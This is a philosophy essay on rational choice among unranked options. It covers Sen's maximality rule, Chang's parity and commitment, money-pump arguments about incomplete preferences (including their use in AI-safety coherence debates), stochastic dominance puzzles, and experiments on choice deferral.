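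Under condition ρ, a hard pair can make a larger menu hard. Suppose the function selects neither plan from any unranked pair. Plan A is unranked against B, C and D, so by ρ the function can select none of those three from the full menu. Applying ρ to the same pairs with the roles reversed excludes A too, so the function selects nothing. But one unranked pair doesn't make every larger menu hard, because the function would select a new plan that beat all four.

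In this framework, two options count as unranked only if the choice function selects neither, so anyone who permits both will appear to think them equally good. The theorems therefore don't establish that an unranked pair leaves nothing to choose.

Sen's rule violates γ+. It permits both plans when the choice is between A and D, and both when the choice is between A and C. γ+ would then require it to permit D when all three are available, but it excludes D because C dominates D. γ+ is plausible only if selecting D alongside A means that D is at least as good as A. Someone who permits D because it is unranked against A therefore has no reason to accept γ+ or to treat the violation as an objection to Sen.

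The stricter rules also have an awkward result. When C and D are the only plans, the town can justify building C. If the architects then add A, the town can no longer justify any of the three, although it doesn't think A is better than C.

### Unjustified, painful or undetermined?

Part of the disagreement is about the word "hard". Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, describes difficult choices as specially challenging for the person choosing, and as typically involving momentous consequences and a clash of values. She argues that rational choice theory has no place for them, because if the aim is to maximise some value, the only difficulty is calculating which option does so. Chang, in *Hard Choices*, focuses on cases where the person's reasons don't determine which option to choose, whether or not the choice is painful. In the table, "settled" means the person's reasons favour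 a single option.

| Choice | Painful? | Settled? | Justified under Sen's rule? | Justified if only best options are? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an arm to save one's life | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Taking one of several identical sweets | no | no | yes | yes |
| Lemon sorbet or apple pie, unranked | no | no | yes | no |
| Sophie's children, ranked equal | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sophie's children, unranked | yes | no | yes | no |

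Chang uses the desserts to show that options can be unranked even when the chooser knows them well and little is at stake. A diner may have tasted both and know that neither is tastier, and adding a little whipped cream to the pie may not change that. If only a best option can justify a choice, the diner isn't justified in choosing either dessert. That is at least as counterintuitive as saying that Sophie has a justified choice.

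A permitted choice can also be tragic. Stocker and Williams's argument about regret implies that how much a person loses by a choice is a separate matter from whether the choice was wrong. Sophie may have been justified in saving one child and still grieve for the other for the rest of her life. Sen's rule establishes only that no available option was better. People who find it outrageous to call her choice justified may think this means she has nothing to grieve over, which the rule doesn't imply.

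### When waiting is one of the options

Sen uses Buridan's ass to argue that an animal that can't rank two haystacks should still eat, because starving is worse than eating either one. Jitendranath replies that the harm of starving gives the ass a reason to rank the haystacks as equal. Either haystack is then a best option, so the story no longer supports choosing between unranked options.

Starving would be equally bad for the ass whichever haystack it passed up, so hunger shows only that either haystack is better than nothing, not how the two compare. If the haystacks were equally good, adding a wisp of hay to one would make it the better choice. But an ass that couldn't rank hay against clover before it got hungry may still be unable to rank them when one pile is slightly larger.

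The reply also weakens the example of Sophie. If both children will die unless she chooses, then by the same reasoning she has a reason to rank the two rescues as equal, and her choice is no longer hard. Jitendranath could answer that she has already considered this consequence and still can't rank the rescues, since he accepts that a fully informed person's ranking takes such consequences into account. But then the ass could also have considered the consequence of not choosing and still be unable to rank its options.

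He adds that the downsides are often unknown, and that an agent who could still find a way to rank the options should investigate further instead of treating them as equal. His example is a doctor early in the COVID-19 pandemic who can't rank prescribing an unproven mixture of drugs, including chloroquine, against not prescribing it. The trials are inconclusive, and the drugs can cause fatal heart problems. Investigating is sensible, but the patient goes without the drugs in the meantime. Not prescribing is one of the two unranked options, so if neither is justified, waiting isn't either. Sen had this difficulty in mind when he wrote about decisions that people can't escape.

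### Unbeaten because nothing compares

Chang makes a better objection to Sen. She agrees that it is plausible to call a choice rational if the option chosen is not worse than the alternative. But an option can be "not worse" either because a comparison showed this, as when the two options are equal or on a par, or because no comparison was possible. In the second case, she thinks, practical reason provides no conclusion that could support the choice.

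Her example of two things that can't be candidates for comparison is the number four and a plate of fried eggs, judged by tastiness. The number four is not less tasty than the eggs, because it has no taste at all. It is therefore unbeaten, but that gives nobody a reason to choose it. Being unbeaten can't be enough on its own to justify a choice, because there must also be something to be said for the option.

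Plans A, B and C pass this further test because A would provide homes, B would protect wildlife and C would do some of both. When every option is bad, the reason to choose one may be that it avoids something worse.

Chang would still ask how a choice between truly incomparable options can be justified. As a comparativist, she thinks that how the options compare determines what a person rationally ought to choose. In *Is Incomparability a Problem for Anyone?*, Hsieh (2007) argues that even comparativists can accept justified choices between incomparable options. The town's case suggests one way to see why. C beats D, and no plan beats C. Both are comparative facts, and together they explain why the town may build C and not D, without settling how C compares with A. A strict comparativist can reply that the choice between C and A still has no justification. That is true if the town has to justify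 building C rather than A. If it only has to justify building C, the homes and wildlife that C provides, and the lack of a better plan, seem to be enough.

The difference between parity and incomparability matters here because Chang matches each relation with a response. People should choose the better option, and may pick either of two equal ones. If two options are incomparable, they can only plump for one, which she considers outside the scope of reason. If the options are on a par, a person can rationally commit to one or drift into it. Since a person need not commit, she agrees with Sen that they may take either of two options on a par. She and Sen disagree only about incomparable options.

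It can be hard to tell which case one is in, because a small improvement doesn't settle the choice in either. By Chang's test, options on a par are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood overall, like two essays that both deserve a B for different reasons. The test is easier to apply to essays than to a school and a wood, and she admits that people can dispute where a neighbourhood ends.

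### Picking, wanting and tossing a coin

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in a 1977 paper. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, quotes their definition, under which a person chooses when differences in preference determine what they take. A person picks when there are no such differences. In Ullmann-Margalit's example, a guest may take only one sweet from a bowl of identical sweets. The guest has a reason to take a sweet but no reason to take any particular one.

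Like the guest, the town has a reason to take one of its options and no overall preference among them. Unlike the sweets, the three plans aren't interchangeable, because whichever one the town picks, it gives up something that another would have provided. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, and that each can be as desirable as the other in the right circumstances. If so, the town can justify picking without first finding a reason to prefer A to B.

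Stone also separates picking from a formal lottery such as a coin toss. If two families have equally strong claims to one house, a lottery, unlike picking, gives each the same chance and protects them from favouritism. For the same reason, someone might think that Sophie should toss a coin. The town has less reason to toss one between A and B if nobody has a claim that an equal chance would honour. Chang's workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025) argues that nothing in a hard choice itself, such as where to place a child in foster care, ever makes a coin toss appropriate. She allows that an outside reason, such as being in a hurry, may do so.

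Raz gives the will a role in choosing between incomparable options. Suppose a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, and someone wants the pear. Raz denies that wanting something is a reason to have it, so the desire doesn't make the pear better. But he thinks the desire can make choosing the pear rational once reasons have failed to settle the matter. Chang objects that if the desire mattered from the start, Raz counts it twice, and if it didn't, bringing it in now changes the question.

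She also mentions a different reading of Raz, on which a choice is rational if there is a reason for it and no overall reason against it. The objection has less force on this reading, because choosing either the pear or the banana was already rational apart from any desire. The desire only explains why the person took one rather than the other. This reading is close to Sen's rule, but it also requires a reason for the option.

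### Commitment

Chang thinks people can do more than pick. Some reasons, which she calls given reasons, come from facts about the options, such as the higher pay of a legal career. When the given reasons are on a par, she thinks a person can create a further reason by committing to some feature of one option. Someone who commits to financial security gains a new reason to become a lawyer, and may then have more reason to do that than to become a philosopher. Another person with the same options could commit to intellectual excitement instead.

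A commitment of this kind shapes what a person has reason to do for as long as it lasts. Unlike a promise, it doesn't need anyone else to accept it, and the person can withdraw it a moment later. Given reasons also limit it, so nobody can create an overriding reason to commit murder just by willing it. People who don't commit can drift, acting for a reason without committing to it, as when someone goes into law because it will please their parents.

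A sceptic can ask how a commitment justifies anything, since no prior reason required the person to make it. If building A was arbitrary, first committing to housing and then building A because of that commitment seems just as arbitrary. Chang answers that if reasons always came from outside us, we would only discover what to do and never help to determine it. Her account fits marriages and careers well, because what someone does afterwards depends on whether they stand behind the choice. It is less convincing when applied to a diner choosing a dessert, who seems to need no new reason.

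### Machines that pass hard choices to people

Chang applies this account to software that makes decisions about people. She says current systems can recommend one option, recommend the other or toss a coin. She proposes a fourth output, where the machine would label the choice as hard and pass it to a person. Her example is a hiring committee choosing between Arun, who is very productive, and Bing, who is more creative and a better team player.

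We can illustrate the method with made-up scores. Suppose the machine lets the weight on productivity range from 0.4 to 0.6 and puts the remaining weight on creativity.

| Candidate | Productivity | Creativity | Total at 0.4 | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arun | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Bing | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Charlie | 7 | 5 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Delicia | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

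Neither Arun nor Bing is ahead across the whole range, so the machine reports a hard choice. If the committee commits to productivity, the machine makes the smallest change that puts Arun ahead, here by raising the lower limit to 0.5. The new limit also applies to later applicants, so Charlie now comes out ahead of Delicia, which would have been a hard choice before. If the committee instead drifts into hiring Arun, the machine records the decision but doesn't change the weights, so it still passes the choice between Charlie and Delicia to the committee.

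Chang insists that the committee must actually commit. On her view, the act of committing creates the new reason, so a machine couldn't substitute even a perfect prediction of what the committee would commit to. Someone who rejects that view could still want the machine to report hard choices, so that people know when their values don't settle a decision, but might let it pick for itself when little is at stake.

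She accepts that such systems could never be fully autonomous and would be too slow for some uses. She thinks this is appropriate because a field full of hard choices is poorly suited to automation. The design is still under development, and she says it faces many difficulties.

The results also depend on the order in which cases arrive. Suppose Charlie and Delicia had applied first and the committee had committed to creativity. The machine would have lowered the upper limit to 0.5, which would have put Delicia ahead of Charlie and, later, Bing ahead of Arun. Chang welcomes this dependence, because people's values also develop through the hard choices they happen to face. But the dependence is easier to accept in a person's own life than in hiring, where Arun could lose the job because two other applications arrived before his.

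## Does free choice among unranked options go wrong over time or under risk?

Two choices that are each permissible can add up to a loss. Suppose the town holds plan A, which scores 10 on housing and 0 on wildlife. A developer offers to swap it for plan B, which scores 0 on housing and 10 on wildlife. The town ranks neither plan above the other, so under Sen's rule it may accept. The developer then offers to swap B for A1, a version of A with fewer homes that scores 9 on housing and 0 on wildlife. The town can't rank A1 against B either, so it may accept again. It now has A1, although it could have kept A and had more homes.

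Philosophers call this kind of sequence a money pump, because it can lead people to pay for something they could have kept for free. If the town tossed a fair coin to decide each swap, it would end up with A1 a quarter of the time.

### A money pump against incomplete rankings

Johan Gustafsson gives the argument its strongest form in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*. He grants that the two swaps make a poor scheme for exploiting anyone. The town may stop at B, and then the developer has merely traded one plan for another. But he thinks it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free, so the town goes wrong if it makes both swaps. He argues that the mistake must be the first one:

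1. If a sequence of choices is irrational and the chooser's preferences aren't, at least one of the choices is irrational.
2. The second swap isn't irrational. By then the town can have only B or A1, and it prefers neither.
3. So the first swap is irrational.
4. What the town later does can't affect whether the first swap was rational. The first swap is therefore irrational even if the town goes on to keep B.

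This gives the town a rule of caution. The town should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with anything better. Under this rule, A is the only admissible option at the first step, so the town avoids the two swaps.

Gustafsson then constructs a longer sequence in which the same caution causes the loss. The town again starts with A and can keep it by refusing four offers. A2 is worse than A1, and B1 is a slightly worse version of B.

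| Step | The town can take | If it refuses, it | Admissible at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 (9, 0) | goes to step 2 | take A1 |
| 2 | A2 (8, 0) | goes to step 3 | either |
| 3 | B (0, 10) | goes to step 4 | take B |
| 4 | B1 (0, 9) | keeps A (10, 0) | either |

The last column comes from working backwards. At step 4 the town can't rank B1 against A, so it might choose either. At step 3, refusing B could therefore leave it with B1, which is worse than B, and can't leave it with anything better than B. So it takes B. At step 2 the choice is effectively between A2 and B, which are unranked, so again it might choose either. At step 1, refusing A1 could leave the town with A2 and can't leave it with anything better than A1. It therefore has to take A1, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer.

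The argument works only if the town knows all four offers in advance, since otherwise its loss would show only that the developer knew more. The town must also predict its own later choices, without ruling out any that would be rational when the time came. Some critics of backward reasoning doubt that people should keep trusting their own rationality after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson avoids this objection by assuming rationality only at steps the town can reach without choosing irrationally.

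Gustafsson's assumption about the past, which he calls decision-tree separability, is that what the town may do now depends only on the options it can still reach. He also assumes that preferences are irrational everywhere if they would force someone into irrationality in even one possible situation, so it doesn't matter that a real town will probably never meet this developer. If the argument works, the town should be able to rank any two plans it compares, but it needn't have ranked them all beforehand, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum.

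### Ways to avoid the loss

One reply is that free choice permits a loss but doesn't require one. This is a fair answer to the two swaps, as Gustafsson agrees, but it doesn't help with the four offers, where caution requires the town to take A1.

The town can instead choose a strategy for the whole sequence and keep to it. Before the four offers, the possible outcomes are A, A1, A2, B and B1. Only A and B are maximal, so the town aims for one of them and refuses everything else. A maximal outcome always exists if there are finitely many possible outcomes and strict betterness has no cycles, by the same proof that guarantees a maximal option on a menu. The town could also pick weights for housing and wildlife at the start and use them until the sequence ends. If both weights are positive, it would never end up with a plan that another reachable plan dominated, and it could use different weights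 for the next sequence.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down, which doesn't require a fixed target. After giving up A for B, the town would refuse A1, because A1 is worse than A. Refusing doesn't go against any of its preferences, since it doesn't prefer A1 to B.

Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that strict preference is transitive and the agent foresees the whole sequence of choices. Suppose the town has passed up A and now has two options, one of which the policy rules out because it is worse than A. The town would have to act against its preferences only if the remaining option were worse than the one ruled out. But then both options would be worse than A, and the town would have foreseen this and kept A.

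The policy also stops the longer money pump. By step 4 the town has turned down B, so it refuses B1 and keeps A. By step 2 it has turned down A1, so it refuses A2. This means that if the town refuses A1 at step 1, it can end up only with A or B. A is better than A1 and B is no worse, so the same caution that made the town take A1 now makes it refuse.

The next table gives the effect of each approach after the town has swapped A for B and the developer offers it A1.

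| Approach | Admissible at the second step | Can it leave nothing admissible there? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the past and choose any maximal option | B, A1 | no, if the menu is finite and has no cycle |
| Be cautious at the first step | B, A1, though the town should have kept A | no, for the same reason |
| Accept that the town may lose but doesn't have to | B, A1 | no, for the same reason |
| Keep to a plan to obtain B | B | yes, if B is withdrawn and the town won't make a new plan |
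| Refuse anything worse than an option already passed up | B | yes, if everything left is worse than something passed up |

Thornley's assumptions exclude the last kind of failure, but real choosers don't always meet them. Suppose the town gives up A for B and then discovers that the site is polluted, so that B scores 0 on both values. A1 now dominates B, but both are worse than A, which the town turned down. The policy therefore forbids both of the town's remaining options. The town can fix this by first rejecting any option that is worse than another current one, and then applying the policy only if that would leave at least one option. Here it would reject B and take A1.

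### Whether the past can matter

In an online exchange with Thornley, Gustafsson objected that the town has no reason to rule out A1 at the second step. The town could have had A earlier, but A is no longer available, and A1 isn't worse than any remaining option. He adds that avoiding money pumps can't by itself justify Thornley's policy, because an agent can also avoid them by having complete preferences.

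The second point is correct, but it weakens the case for completeness. If a complete ranking and the policy both prevent the loss, the possibility of the loss is no reason for the town to adopt one rather than the other. Gustafsson needs his separate defence of separability to rule out the policy, and he says that this part of his argument rules it out.

Someone who thinks that incomplete preferences are rational has to give up one of three claims: that it is irrational to make both swaps knowingly, that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, or that only the remaining options matter at each step. Someone who gives up the second claim treats the swaps like two lectures, where a student may skip either one but not both. Gustafsson objects that a rule about sequences can't guide anyone unless it forbids something at a particular moment. A defender might reply that the rule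 does forbid skipping the second lecture after skipping the first. But then what the student may do depends on past choices, so in practice the defender has given up the third claim instead.

The third claim is most plausible when the past would make someone choose a worse option. For example, it is foolish to sit through a bad film just because the ticket was expensive. The town's case is different because it loses nothing by remembering that it turned down A. It has to take B or A1 and prefers neither, so it may as well let its earlier choice decide. This shows that a town with an incomplete ranking can protect itself, but not that taking A1 would be irrational, because a town that may pick freely between B and A1 may pick A1.

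That stronger conclusion requires separating what an agent prefers from what it may choose. The town can have no preference between B and A1 and still not be permitted to take A1, because of how it reached that choice. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley reaches a similar view from a puzzle about someone who can't compare a diving holiday with a safari. He argues that people can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time, and that preference and permission are less closely related than philosophers usually assume.

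### Coherence arguments about artificial agents

The dispute has attracted attention in AI safety, where many writers have claimed that advanced artificial agents will behave as if they maximise expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes on a numerical scale, weighted by their probabilities. These writers usually argue that any other agent would pursue strategies that are worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none, and they often say that "coherence theorems" prove this.

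Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions, including completeness. It does not show that an agent that breaks the conditions will lose anything. Another candidate, the complete class theorem, concerns dominated strategies but assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three conditions also assume completeness, so the case for all four depends on the dispute about A, B and A1.

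Gustafsson's book is about what rationality requires, whereas Thornley wants to know how advanced agents will behave. If an agent can avoid every loss of this kind without acting against its preferences, we can't predict that the threat of loss will make its preferences complete, even if Gustafsson is right that the agent would be irrational. Gustafsson replies that he doesn't see why ignoring the past would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others, but this gives no reason to expect designers to build agents that ignore it.

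According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Sami Petersen developed Thornley's reply into a formal rule for sequences of choices, which protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The paper also reports that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires complete preferences. They require only that an agent be able to complete its ranking coherently, which the town can do by adopting any positive weighting.

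Some critics argue that agents will complete their own preferences anyway. Suppose the town starts with A1 and can swap it for B and then B for A. If it chooses at random, it may keep A1 at the first step. Thornley's policy, read literally, allows this, because the town hasn't turned down anything better than A1. But the town has missed the chance to get A. The critics say that an agent would therefore commit in advance to certain trades, to make it more likely to end with A and less likely to end with A1. They argue that these commitments would make its preferences complete.

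In the discussion of *Why not subagents*, a defender of Thornley's policy, known there as the Caprice Rule, replies that an agent following the rule already makes this shift. The agent's preferences remain incomplete, because in other situations it may still choose either way between B and A, or between B and A1. The defender accepts that the agent must look ahead as well as back. The town should swap A1 for B in this sequence because it can then reach A, but if the only choice is between A1 and B, it may take either.

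The policy could still make the ranking complete bit by bit. Once the town has given up A for B, it acts as though B were better than A1. If it kept a permanent record of everything it had turned down, it might eventually have very few free choices left. It can avoid this by applying the policy only within a connected series of choices. It then has to decide where one series ends and the next begins, which is easy for a single negotiation but harder for a council that revises its plans every year.

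### A coin toss between two boxes

Incomplete rankings also cause difficulty when the agent doesn't know what an option will bring. Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) starts from someone who has no preference between A and B, and would still have none if either were slightly improved. In a version of his puzzle, a fair coin has already decided which of two sealed boxes holds plan A and which holds plan B. One box also contains money for a few extra homes, worth half a point of housing, and the town knows which one.

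| Box | Heads | Tails | Average housing | Average wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A (10, 0) | B (0, 10) | 5 | 5 |
| Bonus | B+ (0.5, 10) | A+ (10.5, 0) | 5.5 | 5 |

If the town looks at its overall prospects, it should take the bonus box. Both boxes give it an even chance of each plan, and the bonus box adds some homes. This choice is supported by stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely to produce something at least as good, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so.

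If the town considers heads and tails separately, it may take either box. If the coin landed heads, the plain box holds A and the bonus box holds B+, which are unranked. If it landed tails, the plain box holds B and the bonus box holds A+, which are also unranked. So the town knows that the plan in the bonus box isn't better than the plan in the plain box, although it doesn't know which plan is in which box.

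At least one box is admissible under both approaches, so the puzzle doesn't leave the town without a choice. The dispute is over whether the town may ignore a free bonus. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that it may not, and they reply to two opposing arguments.

The first is that the town may defer to its better-informed future self, who will know how the coin landed and won't prefer the bonus box. Francis and Gustafsson answer with a case in which one box holds A+ on heads and A on tails, and the other holds A on heads and A+ on tails. The town knows it will prefer one box once it sees the coin, but until then it should consider them equally good. So people shouldn't always adopt an attitude they know they will later have. A defender can limit the argument to cases where the future self will lack a preference, but must then explain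 why lacking a preference deserves special treatment.

The second argument, which Miriam Schoenfield has defended in terms of value, is that gambles matter only because of their outcomes, and the bonus box can't give the town an outcome it prefers to the plain box's. Francis and Gustafsson accept the premise but think it supports the bonus box. On heads, the plain box has 9.5 points more housing and the bonus box has 10 points more wildlife. On tails, the bonus box has 10.5 points more housing and the plain box has 10 points more wildlife. The differences in wildlife cancel out, and the differences in housing favour the bonus box by half a point on average. The bonus box is therefore better because of the housing and wildlife in its outcomes, even though neither outcome is better overall than the plain box's on the same toss.

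They also argue for the bonus box by comparing it with a third box, which holds B on heads and A on tails, with no bonus. The bonus box is better than the third box however the coin lands. If the town doesn't care which side of the coin gives it which plan, the third box is exactly as good as the plain box. By transitivity, the bonus box is then better than the plain box.

A critic may deny that an even chance of two unranked plans is exactly as good when the sides of the coin are reversed. To answer this, Francis and Gustafsson bring in something that is plainly worse than both. Suppose a derelict site scores 0 on both values, and consider four gambles with three equally likely results:

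| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | derelict |
| 2 | derelict | B | A |
| 3 | B | derelict | A |
| 4 | B | A | derelict |

Each gamble differs from the next only by swapping the derelict site with one of the plans. The town can rank the derelict site against both plans, so it has no special reason to care which result brings which. If it treats every such swap as making no difference, gambles 1 and 4 are equally good. Those two gambles differ only by swapping A and B, so that swap makes no difference either.

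The argument relies on transitivity and on the sure-thing principle, by which the town should ignore any result that gives the same outcome in both gambles. The argument is persuasive because a town that resisted it would have to care about the labels on the coin even when choosing between gambles whose outcomes it can rank. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also recommends stochastic dominance when some outcomes are unranked. A town that accepts this recommendation has a smaller admissible set, containing only the bonus box.

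### When a gamble beats a plan that neither of its outcomes beats

Another conflict is harder to resolve. Earlier, a coin toss between A and B had a higher expected score than plan C on both values, although neither A nor B was better than C. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that cases like this bring several attractive principles into conflict:

- **Negative Dominance.** If one gamble is better than another, at least one possible outcome of the first is better than at least one possible outcome of the second.
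- **Independence.** One gamble is at least as good as another if and only if it stays so when we mix both, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.
- **Unidimensional Expectations.** If the outcomes of a gamble differ on only one value, the gamble is exactly as good as getting their average for certain.

For a town that ranks sure plans by dominance and has a transitive ranking of gambles, these three can't all hold. We can run Lederman's proof from plan C, which scores 4 on both values:

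1. An even chance of (2, 4) and (6, 4) is as good as C, because only housing varies and it averages 4. An even chance of (4, 2) and (4, 6) is as good as C for the same reason.
2. By Independence, an equal chance of all four is as good as C.
3. Improve (2, 4) to (2, 6) and (4, 2) to (6, 2). By Independence, the new gamble is better than C.
4. The new gamble gives equal chances of (2, 6), (4, 6), (6, 2) and (6, 4). The first two differ only in housing and average (3, 6). The last two differ only in wildlife and average (6, 3).
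5. So an even chance of (3, 6) and (6, 3) is better than C. But neither (3, 6) nor (6, 3) dominates C, so the town has broken Negative Dominance.

If the town gives up Negative Dominance, it must choose the gamble over C, even though it already knows that it won't consider the result better than C. Francis and Gustafsson think this is acceptable, and give an example. One job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday. Another has an even chance of paying $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values every extra dollar the same, and every extra day the same, could reasonably prefer the first job, even without preferring it to either possible version of the second.

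If the town gives up Independence, it can keep Negative Dominance and may choose either C or the gamble. Lederman prefers this approach and proves that a theory with Negative Dominance and a weaker form of Independence is consistent. But Independence lets people plan for one possibility at a time. Without it, the town might rank one gamble above another, but not rank them that way when a coin toss will decide whether it gets to choose between them. Its plan before the toss could then differ from its choice afterwards, and it would again need a way to keep to its plans. Some economists already reject Independence to allow for certain attitudes to risk, but Lederman doesn't see an obvious connection between those cases and this one.

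Giving up Unidimensional Expectations doesn't help much. A town might value a gamble on housing at less than its average because it thinks the first few homes matter most, or because it dislikes risk. Lederman shows that the conflict remains as long as each such gamble is as good as some sure amount between its better and worse outcomes, and adjusting the probabilities can make it as good as any amount in between.

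The town could also change which plans it leaves unranked. The proof needs two plans that are unranked against C and whose average beats C. The town could avoid all such pairs by leaving unranked only the plans that give up wildlife for housing, and ranking every plan that gives up housing for wildlife. That would be strange for someone who finds housing and wildlife hard to compare, since the comparison should be equally hard in both directions.

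Limiting the weights to a range doesn't remove the conflict either. If the housing weight can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, a coin toss between A and B has an expected total of 5 under every weight. The coin toss therefore beats a sure plan that scores 4.9 on both values, even though neither A nor B beats that plan under every weight. So a town that uses ranges of weights and compares gambles by their expected totals has given up Negative Dominance.

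That seems the better choice if the scores measure how much each extra point matters, because the gamble then offers more of everything the town values. If the town cares about having some of both homes and wildlife, averages leave out part of what it values, and it has a reason to resist Independence. Neither choice requires the town to ignore the bonus in Hare's puzzle. Taking the bonus box is compatible with Negative Dominance because A+ is better than A.

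### Small risks to incommensurable values

A critic might say that risk makes pluralism unworkable. Almost everything people do slightly changes the chance that someone will die. If lives have no exchange rate with convenience, money or pleasure, then nearly every choice, even driving to a shop, seems to involve a trade-off that the pluralist can't assess.

Plan C scores 4 on both values and plan D scores 3 on both, so C is plainly better. Now suppose building C carries a 2 in a million risk of a worker's death, and building D a 1 in a million risk. If the town adds safety as a third value and still ranks only by dominance, it can't rank C against D, because D is very slightly safer.

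| How the town treats the risk | Ranking | Admissible plans |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange rate, and any maximal plan will do | unranked | C, D |
| No exchange rate, and only a best plan will do | unranked | none |
| Safety always comes first | D above C | D |
| A death counts for at most 100,000 points | C above D | C |

The critic is right that the town has no admissible plan if it must choose a best one. But it may be allowed to choose any maximal plan, meaning one that no other plan beats. In that case, adding the risk only removes the comparison between C and D, and removing comparisons can't leave the town without a maximal plan. So the town isn't paralysed in the sense of having no plan it may choose. Doing nothing is another option to compare, since leaving the site derelict has its own risks.

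But an admissible set that excludes almost nothing is still a serious problem. If tiny differences in risk left nearly every pair of options unranked, Sen's rule would still permit a choice but give the town very little help in making it. The town could build D even when C was better on both of its main values and almost exactly as safe.

An upper limit on how much a death counts solves this without setting an exact value on a life. In the last row of the table, the extra risk of 1 in a million counts for at most 0.1 points. C leads D by 1 point under any weighting of housing and wildlife, so it remains better. If C led by only 0.05 points, the two plans would be unranked, provided the town also allowed much lower weights on a death. Pluralists who reject even an upper limit could put safety first in every case, but then an extra risk of death of one in a billion would outweigh any number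 of homes.

They might prefer to ignore small differences in risk, but such a rule can produce a cycle, as Tversky's did. A town trying to avoid paralysis could then have no maximal plan. Small risks also add up, so a thousand separate choices that each carry a risk of 1 in a million together carry a risk of about 1 in a thousand.

Another possibility is to treat a result as neutral when the town can't rank what its options would bring. If nobody dies, or if someone dies whichever plan the town builds, C is better than D. In the rare case where someone dies only if the town builds C, the outcomes are unranked. The town could ignore that case and rank C above D because C is better in the others. Francis and Gustafsson show that this rule can also run in a circle. Suppose each of three gambles has the same three equally likely results:

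| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble beats the second because it is better in result 1 and the two are unranked in the other results. The second likewise beats the third because of result 2, and the third beats the first because of result 3. Each gamble is beaten by another, so maximality permits none of them. If the town compares the overall prospects instead, all three are equally good because each gives the same chances of A, A+ and B, so the town may take any of them.

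## Do people with unranked options fail to choose?

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) repeats a story about the economist Thomas Schelling. He found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, had trouble choosing between them, and bought neither. If the shop had stocked only one, he would have happily bought it.

Sen's rule doesn't permit leaving empty-handed, because Schelling thought either encyclopedia better than nothing, so buying neither was not a maximal option. His behaviour does fit a person who buys only a best option and puts off the choice when there isn't one. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir wrote about this kind of deferral in 1992. Researchers have since run experiments to find out how often unranked options are the cause.

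### What a forced choice hides

Most experiments on choice make people take exactly one option from each menu. If a town takes plan A over plan B, it may prefer A, think the two equally good, or be unable to rank them. Asking again doesn't help much, because a town that switches to B may think the plans equal or be unable to rank them.

An experimenter can learn more by letting people select every option they would be willing to take. Gerasimou (2021) does this in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, using a distinction Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok drew in 2006 between options people think equally good and options they leave unranked. People who think two options equally good should accept both or reject both from any menu containing them. Suppose a town accepts both A and D when those are the only options, but accepts A and rejects D when C is added, because C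 is better than D. If A and D were equally good, C would also be better than A, and the town would have rejected A too. The town must therefore have left A and D unranked.

The test can miss unranked pairs. The town accepts A and B together on every menu drawn from its four plans, just as it would if they were equal. An experimenter can distinguish the two cases by adding A+, a slightly better version of A, to the menu. The town then accepts A+ and B but rejects A.

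Experimenters have also let people pay a little to put off a choice, which measures what they do when a choice is hard. Another method lets people answer that they don't know which option they prefer, which measures what they think about the choice, whether or not they would have put it off.

### Paying to put off a choice

Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews with five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose a headset each time, and the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each person, who then had to make a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they had chosen.

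Winners in the second experiment, in 2018, started with £8. They kept all of it if their final choice matched their first, lost 50p if they had deferred, and lost £6 if they had changed their minds. Deferring therefore cost little and avoided the risk of a much larger loss.

People who could defer were generally more consistent when they chose than people who were forced to choose. Most of those who deferred departed from standard theory mainly by hesitating, and seldom contradicted themselves. A model in which people choose a best option if there is one, and otherwise defer, explained their behaviour better than a complete ranking did. The difference in consistency shrank during the session, which suggests that some people in the forced group were working out what they wanted as they went along.

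Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone can't prove that someone has unranked options. In their first experiment, people could try on the headphones before the final choice, so they may have deferred to learn more. The second experiment removed this explanation by giving them no such chance.

### Selecting several options, or none

Gerasimou recruited 282 people for an experiment and analysed the answers of 273. Each person saw 50 menus of two, three or four options, and could select several options from the same menu. Each option was a pair of £10 gift cards. One group had to select at least one pair from every menu, while the other could defer for a small fee.

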